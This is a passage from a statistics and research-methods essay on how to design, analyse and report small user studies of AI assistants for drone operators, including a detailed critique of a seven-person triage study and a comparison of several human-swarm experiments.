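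Gelman and Carlin's *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014) describes two ways a significant result can mislead. It can point in the wrong direction (a Type S, or sign, error) or be too large (a Type M, or magnitude, error). Gelman and Carlin also published short code that calculates the chance of a sign error and the average exaggeration. For seven operators and a true difference of 0.5, the code gives about a 3% chance that a significant result points the wrong way and an average exaggeration of about 2.4 times.

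As power falls, statistically significant results exaggerate the true effect more and are more likely to have the wrong sign. At 80% power, they overstate the effect by a factor of only 1.12 on average. Exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, and sign errors below about 10%. Gelman and Carlin give the example of a study that reported a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle. Polls had shown little movement during that US election campaign, so Gelman and Carlin considered a true difference of 2 points generous. If the true difference were 2 points, a significant result would have a 24% chance of pointing the wrong way and would overstate the size of the difference by a factor of 9.7 on average.

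The value assumed for the true effect in this calculation has to come from outside the study. If the researchers in the invented study used their own result, a standardised difference of 1.0, they would calculate a power of about 60%, which could be falsely reassuring because that result may be inflated. Earlier workload studies are a better guide, but published effects also tend to be too large, so it is sensible to try several values.

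Statisticians disagree about how useful these calculations are. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, said that he would not typically use the tools because he prefers not to summarise results by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, since the 2014 paper recommends such calculations both before and after data collection. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that they help little with designing or interpreting studies, and that the critical effect size (the 0.92 above) or an estimate adjusted for bias is preferable. For a drone study, the critical effect size is easier to use because it can be put in words any buyer can understand, such as "We could only have found a drop of 9 points or more."

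### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose none of the seven operators approved a route over a crowd. If 35% of operators would approve such a route, the chance of seeing no approvals among seven people would be 0.65⁷, or about 5%. The data are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 35%. When none of n people fail, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| People tested, with no failures | True failure rate could be as high as |
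|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one operator in ten would make a dangerous error, 48% of seven-person studies would still have no such errors. A study that small with no dangerous errors is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe.

Counting decisions instead of people is valid only if every decision carries the same risk, whoever makes it. If each of the seven operators approved ten routes without a failure, the formula gives a limit of about 4% for the 70 decisions. But if the danger comes from a few operators who never open the map, the effective sample size is still seven, and the 35% limit is closer to the truth.

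### Finding problems

Small samples are much better at finding common problems than rare ones. If a problem affects a proportion p of users, the chance that at least one of n people runs into it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A message that confuses 31% of operators has an 84% chance of confusing at least one of five participants. A problem that affects 5% of operators has only a 30% chance of affecting at least one of seven.

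The figure of 31% comes from Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*. They fitted this formula to 11 studies in which users or expert evaluators looked for faults in software. The chance that one person would reveal a given problem averaged 0.31 but ranged from 0.12 to 0.58 between studies. At 0.12, five people would find 47% of the problems, compared with 84% at 0.31. The lowest rate came from a test of a large office package, in which 15 users revealed 145 problems. Of these, 76 had appeared with only one user, which suggests that many more remained. In Nielsen and Landauer's cost estimates, the best number of test users was seven for a small project, 15 for a medium or large one and 20 for a very large one.

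The formula also overestimates the share of problems found when some problems are much rarer than others. Suppose half the problems in a drone interface affect 57% of operators and the other half affect 5%. The average is still 31%, but five operators will find about 99% of the common problems and 23% of the rare ones, or 61% overall. The problems they miss may include the most dangerous ones.

Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, showed how much the results of a small usability test depend on which users happen to take part. After testing 60 users, Faulkner drew random groups from them and counted how many of the known problems each group had found. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of 20 found 95%. These percentages leave out any problem that none of the 60 users encountered.

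The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used Faulkner's results in its guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The agency calls 15 people per user group a "practical minimum" for the final test of a device, so a device for both nurses and patients would need 30. In Faulkner's data, groups of 15 found at least 90% of the problems and 97% on average.

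FDA does not ask manufacturers to estimate how often errors happen. The purpose of the test is to find out which part of the device caused each error and why. In one of the agency's invented examples, three people start flushing an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. Interviews reveal that the options on the screen confused them, and two others mention the same confusion although they made no mistake. The manufacturer redesigns the screen, and nobody makes the error in a second test. (If 15 people took that second test, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%.)

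Drone researchers can copy this method. If one operator sends the Red drone home instead of the Yellow one because their buttons are next to each other, that is enough reason to move the buttons.

### Few people, many trials

*Small is beautiful* (Smith and Little, 2018) defends psychology experiments in which a handful of participants each complete hundreds of trials, so that researchers can test for an effect in each person separately. Each participant then counts as a repetition of the whole experiment. Vision research has long worked this way, often with only two or three practised observers, and Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered his law of forgetting in the 19th century by testing only himself.

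Smith and Little simulated four people who each gave 400 response times in each condition. They varied how many of the four people's response times showed an interaction between two features of the task. Tests on each person's own data detected even the smallest interactions more than 90% of the time. A standard test on the group average did as well only when all four people had the interaction. When one person lacked it, the group test's power fell from nearly 100% to about 30%. Researchers using the average might have concluded that there was no interaction even though three of the four people had one.

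A drone study could use this design for quick, repeatable judgements. Suppose an operator reviews 400 saved routes, half on a plain map and half on a map with the AI's explanation beside it, and each half includes 100 wrong routes. At 20 seconds per route, this takes a little over two hours. If the operator catches 50 wrong routes with the plain map and 70 with the explanation, the improvement is 20 percentage points, with an interval from about 7 to 33, which is good evidence that the explanation helped this operator.

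If three of seven operators each show a significant effect in their own data, chance is an unlikely explanation. With a 5% false-alarm rate per person, three or more false alarms among seven people would happen in about one study in 270. But this shows only that the effect exists in some people. Even if all seven showed it, up to 35% of operators might not, according to the zero-failure limit.

Extra trials also can't remove real differences between people. Suppose the standard deviation of 10 in the invented workload study combines genuine differences in how much the AI helps each operator (6 points) with random variation between missions (8 points), since 6² + 8² = 10². If everyone flew four missions in each condition, the random part would fall to 4 and the combined standard deviation to 7.2, and the interval would shrink from 1–19 to about 3–17. With unlimited missions it would still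 run from about 4 to 16, and narrowing it further would require more operators.

Smith and Little acknowledge that larger samples are right when the aim is to describe a population, when observing people changes how they behave, or when each person can provide only limited data. All three conditions often apply to drone supervision. A buyer wants to know about operators in general, and nobody can give 400 independent workload ratings. An operator who has just seen 200 wrong routes will check the next one far more carefully than an operator on a normal shift. The small-sample design suits questions about how well people can read a map or a message, but is poorly suited to studying trust and complacency.

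### Adding what was known before

Bayesian analysis combines a study's data with a prior, a statement of which effects seemed plausible beforehand, to give an updated estimate. Researchers can then report the probability that the effect is larger than some useful amount, which is easy to interpret. With a sample as small as seven operators, though, the answer depends heavily on the prior.

The table shows the invented study analysed with three priors. Under the open prior, almost any effect is plausible. The sceptical prior is centred on no effect, and a change of more than 10 points either way is unlikely under it. The hopeful prior is centred on a drop of about 15 points.

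| Prior | Estimated drop | 95% interval | Probability that the drop is more than 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open (average 0, standard deviation 50) | 9.9 | 3 to 17 | 90% |
| Sceptical (average 0, standard deviation 5) | 6.4 | 0 to 12 | 67% |
| Hopeful (average 15, standard deviation 5) | 11.8 | 6 to 18 | 99% |

These intervals are a little too narrow because they were calculated as if the standard error were known exactly. A developer with the hopeful prior and a buyer with the sceptical one could reach different conclusions from the same seven people. If 70 operators had given the same average and spread, the three estimates would lie between 9.5 and 10.3, so the choice of prior would hardly matter.

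A Bayesian analysis doesn't make a small study more informative unless the prior contains real information. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) used Bayesian methods to compare ways people and artificial agents communicate. The researchers then simulated their experiments 1,000 times. With 25 participants, only 41% of the simulations clearly supported the main hypothesis. That figure may be too high, because the simulations were based on the study's own estimates, which Gelman and Carlin warn against.

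A hierarchical model uses a similar idea within one study. It estimates an effect for each operator and for the group, and pulls unusual operators' estimates toward the group average. Smith and Little note that this pull, called shrinkage, is strongest when each person contributed little data. Operator 1's drop of 24 might become 18, which is probably closer to what would happen on another mission. But the model depends on an assumption about how operators vary, and seven people provide little evidence about that variation.

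Researchers who use Bayesian methods in a small study should fix the prior before seeing the data and explain where it came from. They should also show the result with both a sceptical prior and an open one, and tell readers if the conclusion changes.

### What a report should print

The most useful thing a small study can publish is its full data. Seven rows take up less space than a bar chart and let readers try any other analysis. The report should include:

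- each operator's score in both conditions, with all six ratings, the order of the missions and any missing or excluded data
- a chart with one line per operator
- the average paired difference with its 95% interval, and how many operators went up, down or stayed the same
- the test that the researchers chose in advance, with its exact p-value, and a label on any analysis they added later
- the smallest difference that could have been significant, and the number of operators a more realistic effect would need
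- errors as counts, such as "2 of 7", with an account of what happened each time and the upper limit when the count is zero
- for a Bayesian analysis, the prior and the results under at least one other prior.

Bartlett and colleagues think that studies with low power are still worth publishing when participants are scarce, as long as researchers explain why they couldn't recruit more people and word their conclusions cautiously. For the invented study, the explanation and conclusions might read as follows.

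Seven pilots rated their workload 53 on average when plotting waypoints and 43 with the AI. The score fell for five pilots, rose for one and stayed the same for one. The average drop was 10 points (95% interval 1 to 19; planned Wilcoxon test, p = 0.06). We could recruit only seven trained pilots, which gave us an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 13 points. The true drop may be smaller than the one we found. No pilot approved the unsafe route, but the true approval rate could be as high as 35%.

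The interval leaves out zero while the p-value is above 0.05, because the two methods make different assumptions. The researchers should print both anyway.

Publishing individual data can also identify people. In a unit with eight drone pilots, colleagues may recognise the only one with 3,000 flying hours, and that pilot may not want a supervisor to read their frustration rating of 90. Researchers can report experience in broad bands, list the pilots in random order and, before the first mission, ask for consent to publish individual scores.

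## Judging a seven-person drone study step by step

Saha and colleagues published *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* in July 2026. Most of the paper is about engineering a system that connects a vision-language model (a language model that can also interpret images) to a drone's mission software and to the people running a disaster response. They also test the system on seven people, and that short test has most of the problems a reader has to look for in a small drone study.

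### What the seven people did

The participants worked through a simulated triage mission, in which the operator uses a drone to help decide which casualties need help first. They had a five-minute demonstration, then a task of about five minutes. They answered three workload questions twice, once for the mission with the AI assistant and once for the mission without it, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They also rated two statements about trust in the AI and two about the clarity of its messages, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each person gave ten answers, for a total of 70.

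| | Average without the AI | Average with the AI | Median without | Median with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2.29 | 1.43 | 3 | 1 |
| Effort | 2.43 | 1.43 | 2 | 1 |
| Frustration | 2.86 | 1.86 | 3 | 2 |
| Trust | not asked | 4.64 | not asked | 4.5 |
| Clarity | not asked | 4.50 | not asked | 4.5 |

Every workload average fell by about one step out of a possible four, and the trust and clarity ratings were close to the top of the scale.

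### Working back to the ratings

With only seven participants, a reader can work out the total of the ratings from their average. Brown and Heathers (2016) explain in *The GRIM test* that whole-number ratings must add up to a whole number. The average rating for mental demand is 2.29, and multiplying it by seven gives 16.03, so the ratings must total 16, and 16 divided by 7 does round to 2.29. The average of seven whole numbers can only end in .00, .14, .29, .43, .57, .71 or .86, so most typing errors in an average would show up.

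All eight published averages pass this test, which counts in the paper's favour. Brown and Heathers were able to apply it to 71 psychology articles, and 36 contained at least one average that looked impossible.

The total for mental demand fell from 16 to 10. A drop of six steps among seven people means that at least one person did not improve, and the median shows that there were more. If the median without the AI was 3, four people answered 3 or higher, which accounts for at least 12 of the 16 points. The ratings must then have been either 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 or 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 4. In both cases at least two people chose the lowest rating without the AI, so they could not go lower with it. At most five people can have reported an improvement, so the sign test (the exact test that counts ups and downs) cannot give a p-value below 0.0625.

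The effort ratings are less certain. Their total fell from 17 to 10, and the box plot marks one baseline rating near 4 as an outlier. Under the usual rule for drawing box plots, the baseline ratings must have been five 2s, a 3 and a 4. But no published data match each person's first rating to their second, so several patterns of individual change are possible.

| How much each person's effort rating fell | Lower | Unchanged | Sign test | 95% interval for the average drop |
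|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.016 | none, because the drops don't vary |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 6 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 3 | 0.125 | −0.1 to 2.1 |

In the first pattern the AI helped everyone a little. In the third it helped two people a lot, two a little and three not at all. Both patterns match the published averages and medians, but a developer would respond to them very differently. If one person found the mission harder with the AI, the sign test's p-value could rise to 0.22. For the frustration ratings, the p-value could be anywhere from 0.016 to 0.25 even if nobody found the AI more frustrating.

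*unsum*, a free package for the statistics program R, can do this kind of reconstruction for larger studies. It lists every set of ratings that fits a given average, standard deviation, sample size and scale. Ratings from seven people can be reconstructed by hand, though publishing the seven rows of data would have made that unnecessary.

The lowest clarity score was 3.5, which Saha and colleagues interpret as "moderately strong" clarity. That score is the average of one person's two answers, so they must have answered 3 or lower at least once. A sentence on what that person found unclear would have been more useful to a developer than the average.

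### What the design can't separate

Saha and colleagues used three of the six NASA-TLX scales. Leaving out physical demand matters little for someone at a screen, but leaving out time pressure is harder to defend, because they write that triage requires quick decisions under time pressure. An operator who has to read the assistant's messages as well as watch the drone could feel more rushed with the AI, and none of the three scales would measure that directly. They also left out the scale on which people rate how well they did, so no workload question covers results.

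The mission was easy even without the AI. On a scale converted to 0 to 100, baseline ratings averaged about 32 for mental demand, 36 for effort and 46 for frustration. With the AI, at least four of the seven people gave the lowest possible rating for mental demand, and at least four did so for effort. The AI may have helped them more than the ratings could show, or they may have needed little help. Saha and colleagues list multiple victims, low-battery alerts, communication delays and changing priorities as things to add in later studies. A responder would most want an assistant in those conditions, but the assistant is also most likely to make mistakes in them.

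A bigger problem is that Saha and colleagues don't report the order of the two conditions. If everyone started without the AI, practice could explain the whole result for effort. If practice lowered each person's rating by one step, the smallest change the scale can record, the averages and medians would come out exactly as published. After a five-minute demonstration, most people would probably find a second attempt easier.

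Participants also knew when they had the AI. The second experiment in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* suggests that this knowledge can make an AI seem more helpful without lowering reported workload. The analysis covered 75 people who solved 40 word puzzles on their own and 40 with an AI that supposedly read their stress through a webcam and adjusted the difficulty. The AI did not exist, and the puzzles were equally hard. People expected to solve about 24 puzzles with it and 21 without it, and they still rated it as more helpful afterwards, although they solved 61% either way. Their NASA-TLX workload scores averaged 72 with the sham AI and 67 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and a placebo effect would have lowered the score with the AI.

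Expectation is therefore a better explanation for the trust ratings than for the drop in workload. The evidence comes from online word puzzles, though, and participants who meet the developers in person have more reason to give kind ratings. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* reports a thought experiment about a virtual reality illusion in which the design made the hypothesis obvious. Participants gave answers that fitted the hypothesis even when they did not experience the illusion. The hypothesis is also obvious in a study that compares a mission with and without an AI assistant.

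Saha and colleagues asked about trust and clarity only in the AI condition because the baseline had no assistant. That is a fair reason for leaving out trust in the AI, but they could still have asked how clear the ordinary display was. If people had rated that display 4.5 as well, the AI's 4.50 for clarity would not have shown an advantage.

They also don't report whether the assistant made any mistakes. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded AI Reasoning* (2025), which covers small drones in search and rescue, warns that giving AI models more autonomy raises the risk that errors such as hallucinations lead to flawed decisions. The average trust score of 4.64 could describe trust in software that worked for a few minutes, or it could be an alarming sign that nobody noticed the assistant's errors.

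Finally, the participants were used to playing games, and Saha and colleagues don't describe any of them as emergency responders. People who play games may find a simulated drone easy to handle, which would help explain the low baseline ratings. Responders might find the controls harder and the triage decisions easier, so the AI could help them more or less than it helped these seven.

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) shows a way to use both kinds of participant. People recruited online and domain experts acted as an emergency responder monitoring an aerial search. Each online participant watched one of five videos, which kept the session short, while the experts watched all five in random order. All of them then answered questions that tested their situational awareness.

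### Which of the paper's claims hold up

| What Saha and colleagues write, in short | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings fell on all three workload questions | Supported | The totals fell by 6, 7 and 7 steps |
| Participants rated trust and clarity highly | Supported | Their answers total 65 and 63 out of a possible 70 |
| The AI helped reduce workload in the simulated task | Suggestive | Practice could have done the same, and half the scales are missing |
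| Frustration was the most noticeable burden without the AI | Suggestive | Its total is three steps above effort's, and one person's rating near 5 accounts for much of that |
| Participants found the assistant dependable | Suggestive | It is their opinion after a few minutes, with no count of errors |
| This kind of assistance can improve operational effectiveness | Unsupported | The results include no times, victims found or correct decisions |
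| The work advances human–machine teamwork that can scale up | Unsupported | Extending the system to several drones is on the list of future work |

The claims about the seven people's answers are sound. The claims about what caused those answers are weaker, and the claims about real emergencies are weaker still.

Saha and colleagues deserve credit for limiting their claims. They call the evaluation preliminary, state the number of participants in the abstract, and write that the results "are reported descriptively and should be interpreted with caution". They also publish no p-values, which is consistent with guidance from medicine. Sim (2019) notes in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?* that the reporting standard for pilot trials does not recommend formal tests of whether a treatment works. But under that standard, an extension of the *CONSORT 2010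 statement*, each result should include some expression of uncertainty, such as a 95% confidence interval. Box plots of each condition don't provide that, because they don't show how much each person changed.

The conclusion that contains this caution also describes the evaluation as "demonstrating reduced perceived workload". Quoting that phrase without the caution makes the study's evidence sound much stronger than it is.

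### The best case for publishing it

This paper mainly presents a working system, and its user study is a first check that people can use it. *Pilot and feasibility studies come of age!* lists seven sensible aims for such a check, including trying out the questionnaires, finding out whether people accept the new method and choosing the main outcome to measure. Measuring whether the method works is not one of them. By those standards the study is useful. It suggests that people accepted the assistant after a very short introduction. It also shows that the mission was too easy or the scale too coarse, which researchers should find out before they run a larger study.

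Publishing such a study is also better than keeping it private. Ticona, Liaqat and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *What Do We Mean by 'Pilot Study'*, examined 904 CHI conference papers that mention a pilot study. Only 22.3% gave detailed findings from the pilot, and 6.1% gave no results. These percentages are rough because a language model sorted the papers, and when a person checked its labels for where each paper described its pilot, between 53% and 73% were right. Even so, Saha and colleagues report much more than many papers do.

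Lakens's chapter *Sample Size Justification* also accepts limited money and time as a reason for a small sample. An online tool of the same name suggests that researchers who can't afford enough participants can refrain from drawing inferences and collect the data for a future meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies.

*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* argues that studies with too few participants add little insight, because they mostly miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. This objection is strong against a small study that claims to have found an effect, but weaker against one that publishes its data for others to combine. Smith and Little's defence of small samples doesn't apply to this study, because it relies on many precise measurements from each person. Here, each person gave one rating per question and condition,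 on a five-point scale.

On balance, Saha and colleagues were right to publish, but researchers can't make full use of the results in a meta-analysis without knowing how much the seven drops varied. The standard deviation for effort could be anything from 0 to about 1.5. Releasing the seven rows of data would let researchers calculate it exactly.

The same gap makes the study a poor basis for planning the next one. A standard calculation would give a sample size of five or six operators if the effort ratings followed the second pattern in the table above, and about 13 if they followed the third. Sim argues that researchers shouldn't base sample size on a pilot's effect, which only indicates what they might find. They should first decide how large a drop would matter to a responder. They can take the standard deviation from a pilot, since they can correct it as data come in. *Sample size determination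 across study designs in health professions education research* gives 12 people per group as a common rule of thumb for estimating that spread, so seven is a small sample even for this purpose.

A funder also should not use a result like this one to decide whether to continue. In Sim's simulations of pilot studies, researchers continued whenever the measured effect was larger than the smallest useful one. They still continued 19% of the time when the treatment did nothing, and they wrongly stopped 19% of the time when its true effect was twice the smallest useful one.

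### The same seven people, used better

Most of the weaknesses above are unrelated to the number of participants. The first change is to recruit seven people from one fire or rescue service and ask each to take part for half a day instead of a few minutes.

The second is to repeat the comparison within each person. Tanious and Onghena (2019), in *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research*, describe how to run a full experiment on one individual. In their example, researchers tracked a woman's mood over six menstrual cycles, three with a hormone supplement and three with a placebo. The researchers picked the order at random from the 14 that never gave the same treatment three times in a row. Tanious and Onghena kept her six scores in place and calculated the difference between supplement and placebo under each of the 14 orders. Eleven were more favourable to the supplement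 than the real order, so the p-value was 11/14, or 0.79, and they found no sign that the supplement helped her.

With 14 orders, the smallest possible p-value for one person is 1/14, or 0.07. Eight missions, four with the AI and four without, allow 34 orders under the same rule, which lowers the smallest p-value to 0.03. An operator reaches it when all four AI missions get lower workload scores than all four others. By chance alone, three or more of the seven operators would reach it in only about one study in 1,200. Eight ten-minute missions with two minutes of questions after each take a little over an hour and a half, plus training and breaks. The ratings should run from 0 to 100, because a five-step scale would produce too many ties.

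Random order spreads practice across both conditions, but it doesn't remove what operators learned from the AI. If trial runs suggest that this matters, researchers can instead start everyone without the AI and introduce it at a different, randomly chosen point for each person. With 12 missions, the seven starting points can run from after the third mission to after the ninth. If workload falls for all seven operators when the AI is introduced and not before, practice can't easily explain the drop. The simulations in *Power of a randomization test* suggest that six participants are enough for 80% power in this kind of design if the effect within each person is large, and ten if it is medium. For a small effect, even 12 participants gave less than 50% power. Seven operators would therefore be enough only for a large effect.

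The baseline should change too. Both conditions can have the same message panel, with a simple script writing the baseline messages from flight data, such as "Drone at point 4, battery 62%". Researchers can call the two versions A and B. Much like a placebo control in medicine, this baseline lets the study measure only what the AI adds to the panel. Participants can also rate the messages for trust and clarity in both conditions.

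The remaining changes are small:

- Make the mission harder in trial runs until baseline workload is near the middle of the scale.
- Ask all six NASA-TLX questions.
- Record how many victims each operator finds and sorts correctly, and how long it takes.
- Plant one visible error in two of each person's four AI missions, for example a victim marked in the wrong building, and ask operators beforehand how many of the AI's reports they expect to be right.
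- Interview operators about every missed error and every clarity rating in the lower half of the scale.
- Publish one row per person per mission, with their consent.

Performance measures would not remove every bias, since a "new" label alone slightly improved accuracy in Ma and colleagues' experiment. But a label is unlikely to help an operator find a victim when the AI has identified the wrong building.

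This version could show whether the AI lowers workload for particular responders, and whether those responders miss more victims as a result. Fourteen planted errors could reveal a serious failure of supervision, but seven people are too few to show how often operators miss errors. If each person faced a single error, a study would need about 93 people per display to show that a new display raises the share of operators who catch it from 50% to 70%. Testing whether responders benefit more than gamers would take about 26 people in each group, even if the difference were large. A few hours in a simulator can't show how well anyone checks the AI's reports in the tenth hour of a real search.

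## Comparing small studies and moving from simulator to field

A study of seven people can show very little, but other teams have tested similar aids, and the eight studies compared below had more than 90 participants in total. Their combined results would be more informative than those of any single study if the teams had measured the same thing in the same way.

### A language model for search-and-rescue drones

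In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a language-model interface for three simulated drones. One drone maps obstacles, one looks for survivors with an infrared camera and one keeps the radio link open. The operator describes the goal by voice or by marking an image. The model writes a plan and the code to carry it out, and the drones don't fly until the operator approves.

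According to the paper's abstract, task time fell by 64.2%, the success rate rose by 7% and NASA-TLX scores fell by 42.9%. Ten operators (three experts, four with intermediate experience and three novices) each used four methods in ten disaster scenes, for a total of 400 missions.

The last two percentages are differences in points. Success rose from 87% to 94%, and workload fell from 71.2 to 28.3, a drop of 42.9 points or about 60%. Ji and colleagues' poster on the same work correctly gives the drop as 43 points.

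The baseline is a bigger problem than the percentages. Operators in the manual condition had to write, debug and run a Python program for each mission. This took 1,295 seconds on average, versus 463 seconds with the full system. Rescue teams plan searches with mapping software, so much of the 71.2 may reflect the strain of programming. Going by the averages, each person spent about seven hours on missions, half of it writing code.

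The success rates come from 100 missions per method. Even if we treat every mission as independent, the 95% interval for the seven-point improvement runs from about −1 to 15 points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

The other two methods are more informative. A plain language model, without the full system's background knowledge and worked examples, succeeded in only 11% of missions, and operators rated its workload at 68.5, only slightly below programming. The full system without the operator's approval step succeeded in 62%. Letting operators reject a plan and say what was wrong with it therefore saved about a third of the missions. According to the paper's text, this review raised workload from 28.3 to 42.8, but the results table reverses the two numbers, showing lower workload for operators who reviewed the plans.

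Timing also stopped when a mission failed, so a method that crashes early gets a short time. The plain language model averaged 393 seconds, less than the full system's average.

### Seven more comparisons

In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026), 24 people, mostly from a university, used a sheepdog-like robot to herd 25 simulated creatures into a pen in virtual reality. They steered the robot with a joystick in one condition and pressed buttons in the other for commands such as "drive", which it carried out by itself. With the commands, they penned about twice as many creatures and rated their workload 9.66 instead of 11.87 on a 21-point scale. Ten of the 24 still preferred the joystick, and one said they liked to have control at all times. Each trial lasted 90 seconds, and the researchers suspect that short, game-like trials narrow the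 differences between ratings.

The other studies are smaller:

- In *DiffusionCinema* (2026), ten people filmed three camera moves with a drone, using either a remote controller or a written description of the shot.
- In *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), ten people drilled with a robot that they either controlled remotely throughout or left to do part of the work.
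- *HORUS* (2025) compares a mixed-reality display for a team of robots with ordinary remote driving.
- Ahlskog, Bahodi and colleagues (2024), in *Fostering Trust Through User Interface Design in Multi-Drone Search and Rescue*, gave ten Swedish search-and-rescue professionals a prototype over a video call, with and without a heatmap of where a lost person was likely to be.
- Mariano, in *Toward Context-aware LLM-driven UAVs*, a 2026 master's thesis from Milan, compared a drone that remembers what it has seen and learns from feedback with TypeFly, a simpler language-model system. Five people used each.

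The table adds the seven-person triage study by Saha and colleagues. It leaves out *Chat with UAV* because its 60 participants watched clips and never directed a drone, and the 18-volunteer swarm study because its summary figures contradict each other.

| Study | Participants | Compared with | Workload or trust measure | Result, without the aid and then with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 10 operators of mixed experience | Writing Python code | Weighted NASA-TLX, 0 to 100 | 71.2, then 28.3 |
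| Yadav and colleagues | 24, mostly from a university | Joystick | Raw NASA-TLX, 21 points | 11.87, then 9.66 |
| *DiffusionCinema* | 10, aged 18 to 31 | Remote controller | NASA-TLX | 58.1, then 21.6 |
| *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* | 10 | Full remote control | Raw NASA-TLX | 61.7, then 32.9 |
| *HORUS* | Probably 10 per interface | Remote driving only | NASA-TLX questions, 1 to 5 | 2.48, then 2.43 |
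| Ahlskog and colleagues | 10 drone professionals | Same screen without the heatmap | NASA-TLX, 10 points; 12 trust questions | One trust question changed significantly |
| Mariano | 10, five per system | Simpler language-model drone | Own questions, 1 to 5 | Low confidence in the drone's exploration, then 4 or 5 from all five |
| Saha and colleagues | 7 people used to gaming | Standard drone software | Three NASA-TLX questions, 1 to 5 | Each fell by about one step |

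The two largest drops in workload come from comparisons with writing code and flying by hand, which are hard work for most people. The professionals' results are much less clear. Ahlskog and colleagues report lower workload and higher trust with the heatmap in their abstract, but in their results section they describe the heatmap mission as both slightly more and slightly less mentally demanding. Their one significant result among 12 trust tests could easily be due to chance. Their interviews are more useful. Some pilots thought four or five drones would be manageable, and one wanted to choose between sending a drone home and landing it immediately.

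In the Milan thesis, TypeFly users had little chance to feel confident in its exploration because the system has no strategy for exploring on its own. When an object was out of sight, they had to move the drone step by step.

### How to pool results, and what gets in the way

A meta-analysis weights each study by one divided by the square of its standard error, so precise studies count for more. Suppose three teams use the same questionnaire to compare similar AI intermediaries with plotting waypoints. One is the invented seven-person study from earlier, with a drop of 10 points and a standard error of 3.8. The others find drops of 4 and 14 points, with standard errors of 3 and 5. Their weights are 31%, 50% and 18%, and the pooled drop is 7.7 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 12. The interval from the seven-person study alone was 1 to 19.

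That calculation assumes the true drop is the same for every team. A random-effects analysis lets it vary between teams, which is more realistic, and widens the interval to about 3 to 14. Researchers in this field have pooled studies before. Ahlskog and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis of interfaces for managing drone swarms, but it predates the language-model intermediaries.

The studies in the table would be much harder to pool. Researchers can convert some altered scales (2.21 steps on a 21-point scale is about 11 points out of 100), but they can't combine answers to a question that only one study included. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), for example, uses its own questionnaire, which covers how much the explanations in the drones' alerts helped.

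Different baselines are a worse problem because no conversion can correct for them. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first five studies in the table found drops of about 43, 11, 37, 29 and 1. Their average is 24, but a fire service that already uses good planning software can't expect a 24-point drop from replacing it.

To weight a study in which everyone tried both versions, we need to know how much individual changes varied. Most papers give only the spread of the ratings in each condition, but we can sometimes calculate the missing figure from other results. *DiffusionCinema* reports standard deviations of 15.6 and 10.6 for the two conditions, so the standard deviation of the changes could be anything from 5 to 26. The interval for the average drop could then be as narrow as 33 to 40 or as wide as 18 to 55. Yadav and colleagues report a test statistic (F = 33.12). Its square root, 5.75, is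 the average change divided by its standard error, so the standard error is 0.38 steps and the interval runs from 1.4 to 3.0 steps.

Published standard deviations can also be wrong. *HORUS* reports an average of 2.9 and a standard deviation of 2.38 for one question on a 1-to-5 scale. Ten ratings with that average can't have a standard deviation above 2.1, so either someone's answer was outside the scale or the number is a misprint.

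*HORUS* is still valuable because it reports almost no difference in workload, a result that teams often leave unpublished. If a separate group of ten people used each interface, the data are compatible with anything from a 20-point reduction in workload to an 18-point increase on a 100-point scale. Significant results from studies this small tend to exaggerate the true effect. If teams publish only those, pooling them will produce an estimate that looks precise but is much too large.

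### What a simulator leaves out

In Ji and colleagues' simulator, wind is a spherical zone that appears at a random place, and a drone that enters it fails the mission. *FleetScape* tested its pilots in a quiet meeting room with only the facilitator present. These conditions make studies easier to run and compare, but an operator in the field faces much more.

In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) tested how much a simulation changes people's behaviour. Participants guarded computer servers in two university buildings against intruders and overheating, while patrol robots sent alerts to their phones. Fourteen people did this in the real buildings and another 14 in an on-screen copy.

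Trust, performance and situation awareness did not differ significantly between people working in real buildings and those working at a screen, though with 14 people per group, a moderate difference could easily go undetected. In the last round, overall workload was higher in the real buildings (70 against 58), but the difference across all three rounds was not significant. The type of demand clearly differed, with people in the real buildings reporting more physical demand and those at the screen reporting more mental demand.

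The two groups also used the robots differently. In the real buildings, most people stayed in the monitoring room and described the robots as limited tools, such as pagers. People at the screen tended to patrol and called the robots assistants. Trust scores alone would not have shown this. Walking between buildings explains some of the difference, so the difference may be smaller for drone operators, who sit at a screen in both settings. But Dallas and colleagues also cite a drone training study that found higher mental workload in virtual reality than in the physical version of the task.

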